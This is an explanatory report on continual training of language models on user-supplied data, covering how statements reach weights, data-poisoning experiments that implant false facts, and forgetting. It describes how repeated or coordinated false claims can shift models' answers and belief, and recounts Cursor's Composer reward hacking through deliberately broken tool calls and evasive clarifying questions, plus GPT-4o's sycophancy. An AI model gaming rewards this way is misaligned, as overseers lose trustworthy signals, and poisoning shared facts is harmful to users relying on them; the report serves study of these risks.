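# Continual training of language models on user-supplied information: the stability of shared facts and the tracking of sources

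## How a user's statement can reach a model's weights

Continual training repeatedly updates a language model's weights on new data after the model's release. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and all users share them. When some of the new data comes from users, a sentence that one person types can in principle change the answers that other people receive. Such training could keep a model current, but it could also introduce false claims into the weights or cause forgetting, in which later training makes the model lose the ability to give or use an answer it had before.

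This report focuses on shared facts, meaning claims that people of different views can check against the same public evidence, such as an election result or a ferry timetable. The factual baseline is the set of shared facts for which the answer stays the same across users, models and dates. Whether continual training would weaken that baseline depends first on how a user's statement gets from a chat window into the weights, and how often that happens today.

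### Weights, context and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It repeats this step to produce an answer. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, describes the weights as the strengths of connections between simple units. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs are useful.

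Developers train a language model in stages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists these as data preparation, pre-training, post-training and further improvement after deployment. Pre-training fits the weights to a very large body of text. Post-training shapes how the model answers, in part through preference training, which makes responses that users rated well more likely and those they rated badly less likely. Developers save the result as a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one moment, and can test, release or restore it. Replacing a released checkpoint with an earlier one is called a rollback.

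Once training ends, a model no longer has access to its training text, as xAI (2025), the developer of the assistant Grok, explains in its consumer FAQ. Only the text's effect on the weights remains. The model also receives text along with each question, including the conversation so far. This text, called the context, influences that one answer without changing the weights.

### Four places a statement can go

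Suppose a user tells an assistant that the Sunday ferry to a certain island has stopped running. At a minimum, the statement enters the context of the current conversation and may affect the assistant's next replies. That influence ends when the conversation does. Transformer points out that even telling a deployed model it did a good job does not by itself change its weights.

The product may also save a note in a personal memory, which is a database outside the model, and copy it into the context of that user's later chats. An assistant can therefore seem to remember someone while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI gives users separate settings for memory and model training, and uses temporary chats for neither.

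If the user posts the news about the ferry in public, it can enter a retrieval index. Retrieval means fetching documents from outside the model and placing them in its context before it answers. xAI describes Grok as able to search the web and public posts on the social network X in real time, so a post could shape the answer a stranger gets soon after it appears, without any training. Readers can still open the post, check its date and dispute it, and its writer can take it down.

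| Where the statement goes | Whose answers it can change | What remains to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | That user's, until the conversation ends | The transcript |
| Personal memory | That user's, in later conversations | The stored note |
| Retrieval index | Anyone's whose question brings up the document | The document |
| Weights | Potentially everyone's | No document, only a change in the model's answers |

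Of the four, only the weights can change the answer for everyone without leaving a document that the answer can be traced to. Developers can partly make up for this by recording provenance (who supplied a piece of information, when, and what was done to it) and by using training-data attribution to try to estimate which training examples caused a given output. Later sections cover both methods, along with the option of leaving changeable facts in memory or retrieval.

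### Users' text as training examples

A statement can travel into the weights as text. The user writes it in an account whose settings permit training. The company stores the conversation, and software removes some of the personal details. Staff or software then choose conversations for a training set, and a training run adjusts the weights so that the chosen text becomes more probable. For a text made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity that training reduces is

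L(w) = −Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens; w)

where w stands for the weights. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w). The gradient ∇L(w) gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the text contains the sentence about the ferry, each step makes "stopped running" a little more probable after "the Sunday ferry to the island has". The arithmetic is the same for a true sentence and a false one.

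How a user's claim affects the weights depends on which tokens count towards the loss L. In pre-training all tokens count, so the model is trained to reproduce the user's own words. When developers train on conversations, they often count only the assistant's replies, so the claim affects the weights mainly when a reply repeats or accepts it. OpenAI describes its process only in outline, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies to ChatGPT.

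A user's statement can also reach the training text through a human reviewer. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google uses these suggestions to help its models respond better in future. A user's remark about the ferry could thus reach the weights in a reviewer's wording. The reviewer might check the timetable first or take the user's word for it.

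A single message among a great many normally changes a model very little, so the greater worry is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what a model says or does. A particular concern is coordinated false claims, in which people use many messages or accounts to supply the same falsehood.

### Ratings and behaviour as a reward

Users also affect the weights through their reactions. A thumbs-up, an edit that the user keeps or an annoyed follow-up message can become a number, the reward, and training then makes well-rewarded responses more probable. In a simple version, each step replaces w with

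w + η · A · ∇log p(response | context; w)

where A measures how much better or worse the reward was than expected. When A is positive the response becomes more likely in that context, and when A is negative it becomes less likely.

User ratings carry claims into the weights only indirectly. A thumbs-up could mean that the answer was correct, that it was short, or that it agreed with the user. Suppose a user says that the Sunday ferry has stopped, the assistant repeats this, and the user approves. Training then favours that reply in a context where someone has just made the claim. If another user simply asks for the timetable, the update affects the answer only to the extent that it generalises to that context. The more direct effect may be a stronger tendency to agree with users, the fault for which OpenAI rolled back an update of its GPT-4o model in 2025. Ratings can also reinforce a false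 claim that no user has stated, if the model makes the error by itself and enough people reward the answer.

A correction in words contains more information than a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested a method in which a stronger model receives the user's request, the original reply and the user's complaint, and writes a new reply to use as a training example. If the complaint reads "no, the ferry stopped in March", the new reply will probably contain that claim. The feedback and training-text routes can therefore merge, and a developer who collects only feedback may still be collecting factual claims.

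### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The clearest public case of rapid training on live use comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI tool for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning (RL), or training on rewards. The software records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor's systems condense billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and a training step adjusts all the weights. The team then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so programmers may work with several different checkpoints in one day.

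It helps to train on feedback quickly because feedback is most informative about the checkpoint that produced the response. If the model has changed a lot since then, training on the old feedback is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it is useful. Even fresh feedback is noisy enough to require large batches.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users at the same time. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes or margins of error. Still, these are measurements from a deployed product, which most research on continual training lacks.

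The same account includes two cases of reward hacking, in which training strengthens behaviour that earns reward without doing the job. Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and training made such calls more common until the team counted them as failures. In the second case, which was harder to spot, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

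Cursor's results show that a company can retrain and release a large model several times a day on signals from users, but they do not measure whether such a model learns claims about the world. User signals may be less effective at correcting false claims than bad code. A bad edit tends to break something, and the programmer then removes it. But a user who wrongly believes that the ferry has stopped will be content with an answer that says so, and the interaction may not expose the mistake.

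Live feedback refines Composer, but the model's abilities come largely from other training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an existing model with 1.04 trillion weights, and trained it further, first on a collection of mostly code and then by reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

### What the general assistants do

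There is no public evidence that any general assistant moves facts from user conversations into its shared weights within hours or days. Transformer made a stronger claim in January 2026, that a frontier model's weights stay frozen once it is in use. The large developers do say that they may train on conversations.

Jen King of Stanford University analysed the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some keep the data indefinitely. OpenAI confirms in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations unless they opt out. It excludes business customers' data by default. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether new or resumed chats and coding sessions could train future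 Claude models. It keeps the data of those who agree for five years and the data of those who decline for 30 days. The relevant setting at Google is called Keep activity.

xAI may train on prompts, searches and Grok's own replies, and lets users who have logged in opt out; in some regions people who use Grok without logging in have no such option. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded in November 2026 that xAI's terms still offered logged-in users the choice. For Meta, the owner of Facebook, Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that a revised privacy policy covers the collection of prompts, responses and feedback given to Meta's AI. Collection is a precondition for training and does not by itself show that training follows.

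Opting out of training often doesn't cover feedback. OpenAI says it may train on an entire conversation if a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. When a user who has turned Keep activity off submits feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats with it. xAI may also train on feedback from people who opted out. A user who only means to rate a response can therefore also submit everything they asserted.

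OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI say in these notices what they may do with conversations, but not how long after a chat they may use it in training. A five-year retention period is at least more consistent with collecting data for later models than with updating a model on new information overnight.

The public statement closest to a claim of fast learning comes from xAI. After Grok 3 posted antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025, the company said that its millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", CBS News reported. This describes users pointing out faults and staff deciding what to retrain, rather than a model that automatically learns from users' claims.

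Common ownership could narrow the gap between the coding tool and the assistants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, had acquired Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. A company that runs a five-hour training cycle for a coding model has much of the infrastructure it would need to try the same with an assistant, but the purchase is not evidence that it has done so.

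### Why developers want to learn from use

A model in use meets situations that its training did not contain. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that developers now throw away their most valuable data. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes into answering users. That work does little to improve the model, even though what people want and where the model goes wrong become clear only in use. Developers can simulate coding tasks thousands of times, but they cannot do the same with running a business or winning an election. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor give a similar but narrower reason for learning from use, having found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer.

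Patel himself raises a serious counter-argument, that a model whose context can hold months of work might learn a job there without any change to its weights. He doubts that this scales, because the stored text keeps growing with every user, whereas learning in the weights compresses experience and may help the model generalise from it.

All of this assumes that users' reactions contain something worth learning, and research is divided on whether they do. Liu and colleagues examined two collections of real conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people compare models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Late in long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts,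 apparently because some users praise a model for complying with a request it should refuse, so praise may be an unreliable guide. Training on replies rewritten in response to complaints improved results on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback seems unhelpful largely because of how its effect is measured. They asked models to revise flawed replies with and without the user's feedback, and had another model judge whether each revision dealt with the complaint. On feedback from real conversations, including the feedback raised the share of revisions that did so from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For cases where only the revision made with feedback succeeded, they asked a judge model which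 of the two revisions was better overall. It chose the successful one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Such a judge would make useful feedback look worthless. A result from the earlier study is consistent with this. On the LMSYS data, a scoring model preferred the rewrite informed by feedback to a fresh reply in 48% of pairs when it could read the feedback, and in 19% when it could not.

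The newer result is good evidence that complaints contain usable information, but it does not show that retraining on them works, because the feedback went into the models' context and no weights changed. The figures for real conversations are also weakly supported, because human annotators and the judge model agreed only slightly better than chance on those conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is full agreement), compared with 0.81 on an artificial set.

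Shared facts pose a further difficulty because users can be wrong. In the artificial set, the researchers had a model insert an error and then write the matching complaint, so the "user" was generally right. On real conversations, the test measures whether a revision did what the user wanted, even if the user wanted something false. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did filter the real feedback, keeping only complaints that should apply to everybody who asks the same question. This removes matters of taste, such as a wish for the pasta recipe to be vegan, but a confident and mistaken correction about a ferry could still pass.

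### Three kinds of instability

Retraining on what users supply could unsettle a shared fact in different ways, which call for different tests.

An assistant is unstable over time if it gives different answers to the same question on different dates although the fact has not changed. If the ferry company cancels its Sunday service, a new answer that reflects the change is a successful update. If the weights are updated every five hours, two people who use the same product in the morning and evening of one day may get answers from different weights.

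Instability across questions occurs within a single checkpoint, when the model's answers to different questions contradict each other about the same fact. For example, an assistant might answer that the ferry does not run on Sundays when asked directly, but include a Sunday ferry in a plan for a weekend on the island. Training may change answers to questions worded like the new examples without changing how the model uses the fact elsewhere.

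Instability across users and models means that different people get, or different models give, conflicting answers to the same question on the same day. Personal memory can cause this by altering the context, and separate training can cause it by altering the weights. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM AI architect Gabe Goodhart says that fixed weights help people trust a model because what worked yesterday should work today. He adds that a model which learned continuously "could behave differently for different users". Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Differences in tone or coding style don't harm the factual baseline, but differences in facts such as timetables do.

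Single answers are a poor way to detect any of this, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer differently twice in a row with the same weights. Researchers who can read the probabilities use the log-likelihood difference, which is the log-probability a model gives the true answer minus the log-probability it gives a chosen false one. Suppose a checkpoint assigns 0.60 to the true answer about the ferry and 0.20 to the false one. The difference, in natural logarithms, is 1.10. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.35, the difference drops to 0.25. The true answer is still more likely than the false one, so a test that recorded only the top answer would show no change.

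## How repeated false statements change a model's answers

Training makes true and false sentences more probable in the same way, so repetition can decide which answer a model gives. Many documents name Paris as the capital of France, but if the model is later trained on enough documents that name Marseille, it will learn that answer instead.

A simplified case shows where the procedure leads. Suppose the sentence "The capital of France is" has only two endings in the training data, with a share q of the examples ending in "Marseille" and the rest in "Paris". If the model gives Paris the probability p, its average loss is

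L(p) = −(1 − q) log p − q log(1 − p)

and this is smallest at p = 1 − q. With enough training, the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 10% of the examples are false, Marseille ends up with a probability of 10%, and if 90% are false, with 90%.

During training, an example has more effect the less the model expected it. Each training step raises the score of the next token in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already gave it. If the model gives Paris, the correct answer, a probability of 0.66 and Marseille 0.02, a false example pushes with a strength of 0.98 and a true one with only 0.34. A new falsehood therefore has a strong effect from the start, while repeating a fact the model already has adds little.

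True claims do have indirect advantages, since they are usually more common and help a model predict other text, such as an article about the French parliament. But frequency and style can also favor false claims. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models are more truthful about facts that documents mention more often, and that when claims conflict, models tend to follow the more formal and better-written text.

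### Measuring the preference between two answers

D is the log-likelihood difference from the ferry example. It is positive while the model assigns a higher likelihood to the true answer and negative once the false answer becomes more likely.

Say a model gives Paris a probability of 0.66 and Marseille 0.02. Then D is log(0.66/0.02), or +3.5, and Paris is about 33 times as likely as Marseille. After training on false statements, the model gives Paris 0.15 and Marseille 0.55. D is now −1.3, and Marseille is nearly four times as likely as Paris. D has dropped by 4.8, so the odds of Marseille over Paris have grown about 120-fold.

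D compares only the two named answers. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.011 also give −1.3, but a model with those values would probably name neither city. The log-probability of a multi-token answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which favours short answers. Changes in D on one question are therefore easier to interpret than differences in D between questions.

### Training on nothing but disputed facts

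Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tracked D while they continued to train four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. They paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal, or 7 and 8 for the square root of 49. They generated the wrong answers with GPT-5 and then checked them. The training texts stated one answer or the other in the style of news reports, encyclopaedia entries, forum posts, social media or academic prose. Training covered 52 facts, and the false answer appeared in 10, 50, 90 or 100% of the texts.

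When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. At every level, roughly 25–35% of answers were ambiguous, matching neither the true nor the false answer. False answers therefore replaced correct ones, without an increase in evasive or muddled replies that might have warned a user.

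These results are close to the simple formula. At a 10% share, 8% of the 3-billion-weight model's answers were false, 64% were correct and 28% were ambiguous. Of the answers that named either alternative, 11% were false. This figure counts answers, however, while the formula describes probabilities.

Churina and colleagues' training set contained only texts about the tested facts, and a 50% share means that half the statements about a given fact were false. In a real update, all the statements about that fact would be a tiny part of the data. If ten million user messages included 40 about the island ferry, 20 of them wrong, the false share for that fact would be 50%, but the false messages would make up 0.0002% of the update. The results suggest that obscure facts are more exposed than famous ones, since a few people can produce half of all statements about a ferry, but they don't show how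 many messages it would take to change a deployed assistant's answer.

Some of the texts meant to be false were also partly true. One item replaces the hockey puck with a ball, but two of the five sample texts printed for it describe street hockey, which people do play with a ball.

### Sudden flips in the last layers

The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then moved quickly to the false answer. When all the texts were false, preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. This is roughly 100,000 tokens according to the paper, though its stated batch size would allow about ten times as many.

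Part of the abruptness may come from how the researchers counted flips. A flip occurs when D changes sign, so if a question starts at +3.5 and loses 0.4 at every checkpoint, its answer stays the same for eight checkpoints and flips at the ninth. Whether or not the counting contributes to the abruptness, a developer who monitors D would notice the problem earlier than one who monitors only answers.

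The researchers used a method called the logit lens to locate the change inside the network. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers (36 in the 3-billion-weight model), and normally only the last layer feeds the output stage. The logit lens applies the output stage to an earlier layer to show which answer scores highest there. The preference for the false answer appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. At the last layer, after training on false texts alone, the true answer's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, was on average 7.3 lower than the false answer's. With a 50% share of false texts it was 1.5 lower, and with a 10% share it was still more than 3 higher.

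For the cheetah question, the true answer kept its lead until about layer 26 and then clearly lost it. Churina and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may still store the fact, but the last layers fail to pass it on. The averages across all 52 questions support this less well than the cheetah question does, because they show no clear preference for either answer in the middle layers.

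The researchers also tried activation patching, which copied the internal state of a clean checkpoint into the corrupted model at one layer, just before the answer. This restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in late layers and least well where the false preference was strongest. Patching is useful for diagnosis but hardly as a repair, because a developer who has the required clean checkpoint can simply restore it.

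When the researchers asked for explanations, lightly trained models defended the false answers fluently. One model explained that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. After longer training, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into repeated text and fragments. A developer would notice this damage before release, so the lightly trained models are more worrying.

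General benchmarks did not reliably detect the corrupted facts. Scores on TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, barely moved in most conditions. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply. The paper attributes this drop to the false content, but its control experiment casts doubt on that explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on unpoisoned text lost about 0.15 to 0.17, while models of the same size trained on partly or wholly false text lost 0.12 to 0.16. Much of the decline may therefore be forgetting that would have happened without any false text.

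### From a false answer to a wrong decision

People use assistants for summaries and decisions as well as direct questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a false answer to a direct question carries over to summaries and decisions. Many poisoning attacks rely on a special phrase in the prompt, called a trigger, but this study used none.

Their main experiment is a game called Guess the Capital. They trained each model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained a control version on the same number of true statements in the same positions. They added 1,000 statements of each false claim, built from five sentence templates. In the runs with the smaller Qwen2.5 models, the training data also included 465 true statements about each target country, and the false statements made up about 35% of the tokens. A false claim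 would normally get much less exposure in a real update.

The game shows eight city cards, each with its own code of seven ones and zeros. For each position, the model answers whether the country's capital is one of the four cities with a one there. A fixed rule then picks the city whose code best matches the seven answers. Any two codes differ in four positions, so the rule still picks the right city if one answer is wrong. Because the rule is fixed, the choice of card can change only if the model's answers change. The direct test compares the probabilities the model gives to the true and the false capital as endings to ordinary sentences.

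| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False card chosen, after true → false training | True card chosen, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
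| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

After false training, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons, but chose its card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls did. The decision rule explains some of this gap, because the false card is usually chosen only if it is favoured by at least three of the four answers that separate it from the true one. But the gap also appeared in single answers. On one question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% after truthful training. Lack of skill at the game cannot fully explain the gap either, because Qwen3.5-9B played almost perfectly after truthful training and still rarely chose the false card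 after false training.

A more likely reason is that the models had learned to finish a sentence with the claim but did not apply it in other uses of the fact. A further test of one model with 1.5 billion weights fits this explanation. When Tian and Rizoiu asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, the model answered with the Chilean peso. When they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the euro. Only four prompts met their strict conditions for this test, so it shows that a false fact can enter a chain of reasoning this way but not how often it does.

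The direct test can also understate the damage false statements do to a model. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice switched from the true card to the false one. Their average D per token had fallen from +18.4 to +0.15, so they barely passed the direct test. Some of the damage also looked unrelated to the false statements. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its false-card choices rose by only 10.3 points, because when some answers point to the true capital and others to the false one, together they can indicate a third city.

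### Arson arrests in New South Wales

The paper's second experiment used a real rumour. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained small models (1.5 billion weights, according to the paper's appendix) on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then asked three models per condition 12 questions each about the fires. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 assertions were in answers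 to the ten questions that did not mention arson. The three models trained on the false posts varied a good deal, making 5, 2 and 8 assertions in 12 answers each.

Only seven of the 15 assertions repeated the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133 arrests, so searching for the rumour's number would have missed more than half of the assertions. In a follow-up, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately. When passages referred to arson arrests but gave the correct figure of 24, 58.3% of responses still included the claim of arson arrests. No responses included it when passages gave the number 183 but correctly referred to charges.

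Between an early and a late point in training, replies giving the exact false figure, 183, also fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but the figure's effect on decisions grew. Tian and Rizoiu compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100, both above the true figure. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 comparisons, mostly because the models now answered 133, which is above both thresholds.

This experiment is the closest one here to user-supplied misinformation because it uses real posts and a low share of false text. However, it tests only one claim on very small models, and the models also learned the truth poorly. After training on corrected posts, half of the answers gave a wrong number of charges, and no model ended up answering 24. Developers who train an assistant on a few true messages to keep it current therefore can't count on it to retain the details.

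### What truthful correction restored

Tian and Rizoiu found that removing false statements from the training data did not stop models from repeating them. They first continued training 1.5-billion-weight models on text that left out both the false statements and the countries concerned. After 2,048 further updates, the number of answers that began with the false capital had risen from 121 to 146 of 165.

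Training on the true statements corrected the models' direct answers, but its effect on their decisions depended on how the falsehoods had been introduced. In one version, false statements had replaced the true ones. After the corrective training, these models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models that had never seen the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same training.

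After correction, the models answered the game's questions almost at random. They had not reverted to the false capitals, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards. The same models had played with 81.1–93.5% accuracy before correction, so the correction itself did the damage, though only in models that had earlier been trained on false statements. The paper does not explain how this happens.

In the other version, the training set had kept the true statements beside the false ones. Correction again restored the accuracy of direct answers, this time to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. However, the median D per token was 4.5 to 5.1 in the corrected models, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in models without false training, so a smaller change could make the corrected models give false answers again.

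The collapse occurred in three runs of one small model, each with 11 capitals. Larger Llama and Gemma models also lost the ability to make such decisions after correction, but so did their controls trained on true statements, so the role of the falsehoods is unclear. Still, the result suggests that developers who correct a fact should test how the model uses it as well as how it answers the original question.

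### How firmly trained claims hold under challenge

A model trained on a false claim might abandon it when a user pushes back. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* on a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They trained it on 40,000 artificial documents that treated a false claim as true, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 claims, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F). For comparison, they put the same claims into the context of a model that had not been trained on these documents, using the most convincing prompt they could find.

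Whether the claim was supplied in the context or through training, the model used it in related tasks, such as writing a recipe or code for an oven. The researchers then told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model often abandoned claims from the context but kept most of the trained ones, and the trained model sometimes urged its opponent to accept them. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, longer reasoning did not help the model reject trained claims, at least up to the 1,200 tokens that the researchers tried.

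Differences in the training texts may explain why the effects in Guess the Capital were small by comparison. Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of a fixed number of documents, and found that it had little effect on direct answers but a large effect on indirect uses of the claim. Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence templates, which puts their texts at the low end of that range of diversity. If this explanation is right, thousands of copies of one message would mainly change a model's direct answers, while a rumour that many people discuss in their own words would affect more of its reasoning.

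When Slocum and colleagues trained models on artificial chats and computed the loss on both the user's and the assistant's words, the models learned the claims as well as they did from documents. When they computed the loss only on the assistant's words, as developers often do, the effect was weaker but did not disappear. Naming well-known institutions in the documents, rather than invented ones or none, made almost no difference.

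Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model keep to false claims in its prompt as firmly as to claims trained into its weights. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag, and then put new false claims in the tag. On simple questions, the model answered as though the new claim were its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training. When challenged, it kept to these claims better than to ordinary prompted ones, but less well than to claims trained individually into the weights.

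Their study also found that training a single false claim into models made them worse at telling real entities from invented ones, even though their scores on three general benchmarks stayed within the margin of noise. A false claim may therefore harm more than a model's knowledge of the fact it concerns, in a way that standard tests would miss.

### Which facts resist and which give way

The best predictor of whether a model adopts a false claim is how plausible the model found it before being trained on it. Slocum and colleagues measured this as the probability that the model chose the false option in multiple-choice questions before that training. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims in how well the model adopted them. The ratings the model gave when asked how plausible a claim was predicted much less.

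Claims that contradict basic science, such as a different law of gravity, needed more documents to change the model's answers and held up less well under scrutiny. The model would use the false law to solve physics problems, then mark it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More plausible claims usually changed the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which is a lot of text about one claim but a small amount compared with a large model's training data.

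Churina and colleagues report an apparently opposite pattern, in which common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or dated ones, but their evidence is weak. Most of their 52 facts were the sort found in quizzes, and the cheetah question, judging by its number, is both on their list of the most reliable items and their main example of a collapse. Slocum and colleagues measured prior plausibility directly, so their finding deserves more weight.

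For continual training, the most important category is events after a model's original training data ends. Developers would most want to learn about these events from users, but the weights hold little or nothing that contradicts a false claim about them. An assistant trained on ample text about the capital of France may have learned nothing that contradicts a false report that the Sunday ferry stopped running last week. Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers on a smaller model's internal states to separate true statements from implanted falsehoods. The classifiers caught most of the less plausible falsehoods but missed every false claim about recent events.

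## How new facts displace old ones without any attacker

A shared fact can become unstable even when every statement in an update is honest. Training on one fact changes weights that the model also uses for others, so the model may lose an old answer while learning a new one. Two honest statements can also conflict because the world changed after the first was made.

### One set of weights for many answers

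A model has no separate slot for each fact. Suppose a training step on example a replaces w with w − η∇L_a(w), as in the ferry example. To a first approximation, the loss on some other question b then changes by

ΔL_b ≈ −η ∇L_b(w) · ∇L_a(w)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step also improves the answer to b. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the answer to b barely changes. If they point in opposing directions, the answer to b gets worse. Learning that one island's Sunday ferry has stopped should not affect the answer about the capital of France, but it could damage the answer about a neighbouring island, where an almost identical question has a different answer. L_a does not include b, so the training step does not correct this damage, which can add up to forgetting over many steps.

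### Reciting a fact and using it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this effect by training Qwen3 models on invented facts, one after another. One fact concerns Zorvathine, an imaginary metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers tested each fact with five types of question that did not appear in the training text.

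| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does its phase behave? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How do you make solid Zorvathine liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does it react to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

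Under strict grading, an answer is correct only if it gives the conclusion that the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the relevant fact without answering the question. For example, "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" is a correct response to the question about the vessel only under lenient grading. By that standard, the original model scored 4% on questions about the invented facts, and 91% when the fact was in its prompt. Other language models wrote the facts and questions and graded the answers.

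O'Neill and colleagues compared training on the same sentence repeated in two fixed formats with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. After training on a single fact, lenient scores exceeded strict ones by 26–28 percentage points with the repeated sentence, but by only 3–4 points with varied examples. Repeating the sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently help the model use the fact. Using 24 different prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the benefit does not depend on showing the model how to apply the fact.

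### Twenty facts in a row

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights for each fact (a method called LoRA) and merged it into a 4-billion-weight model before moving on to the next fact. After the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the first nineteen, leaving out the counterfactual questions. Strict accuracy was 1% when every fact was taught as a repeated statement and 46% when every fact was taught through varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

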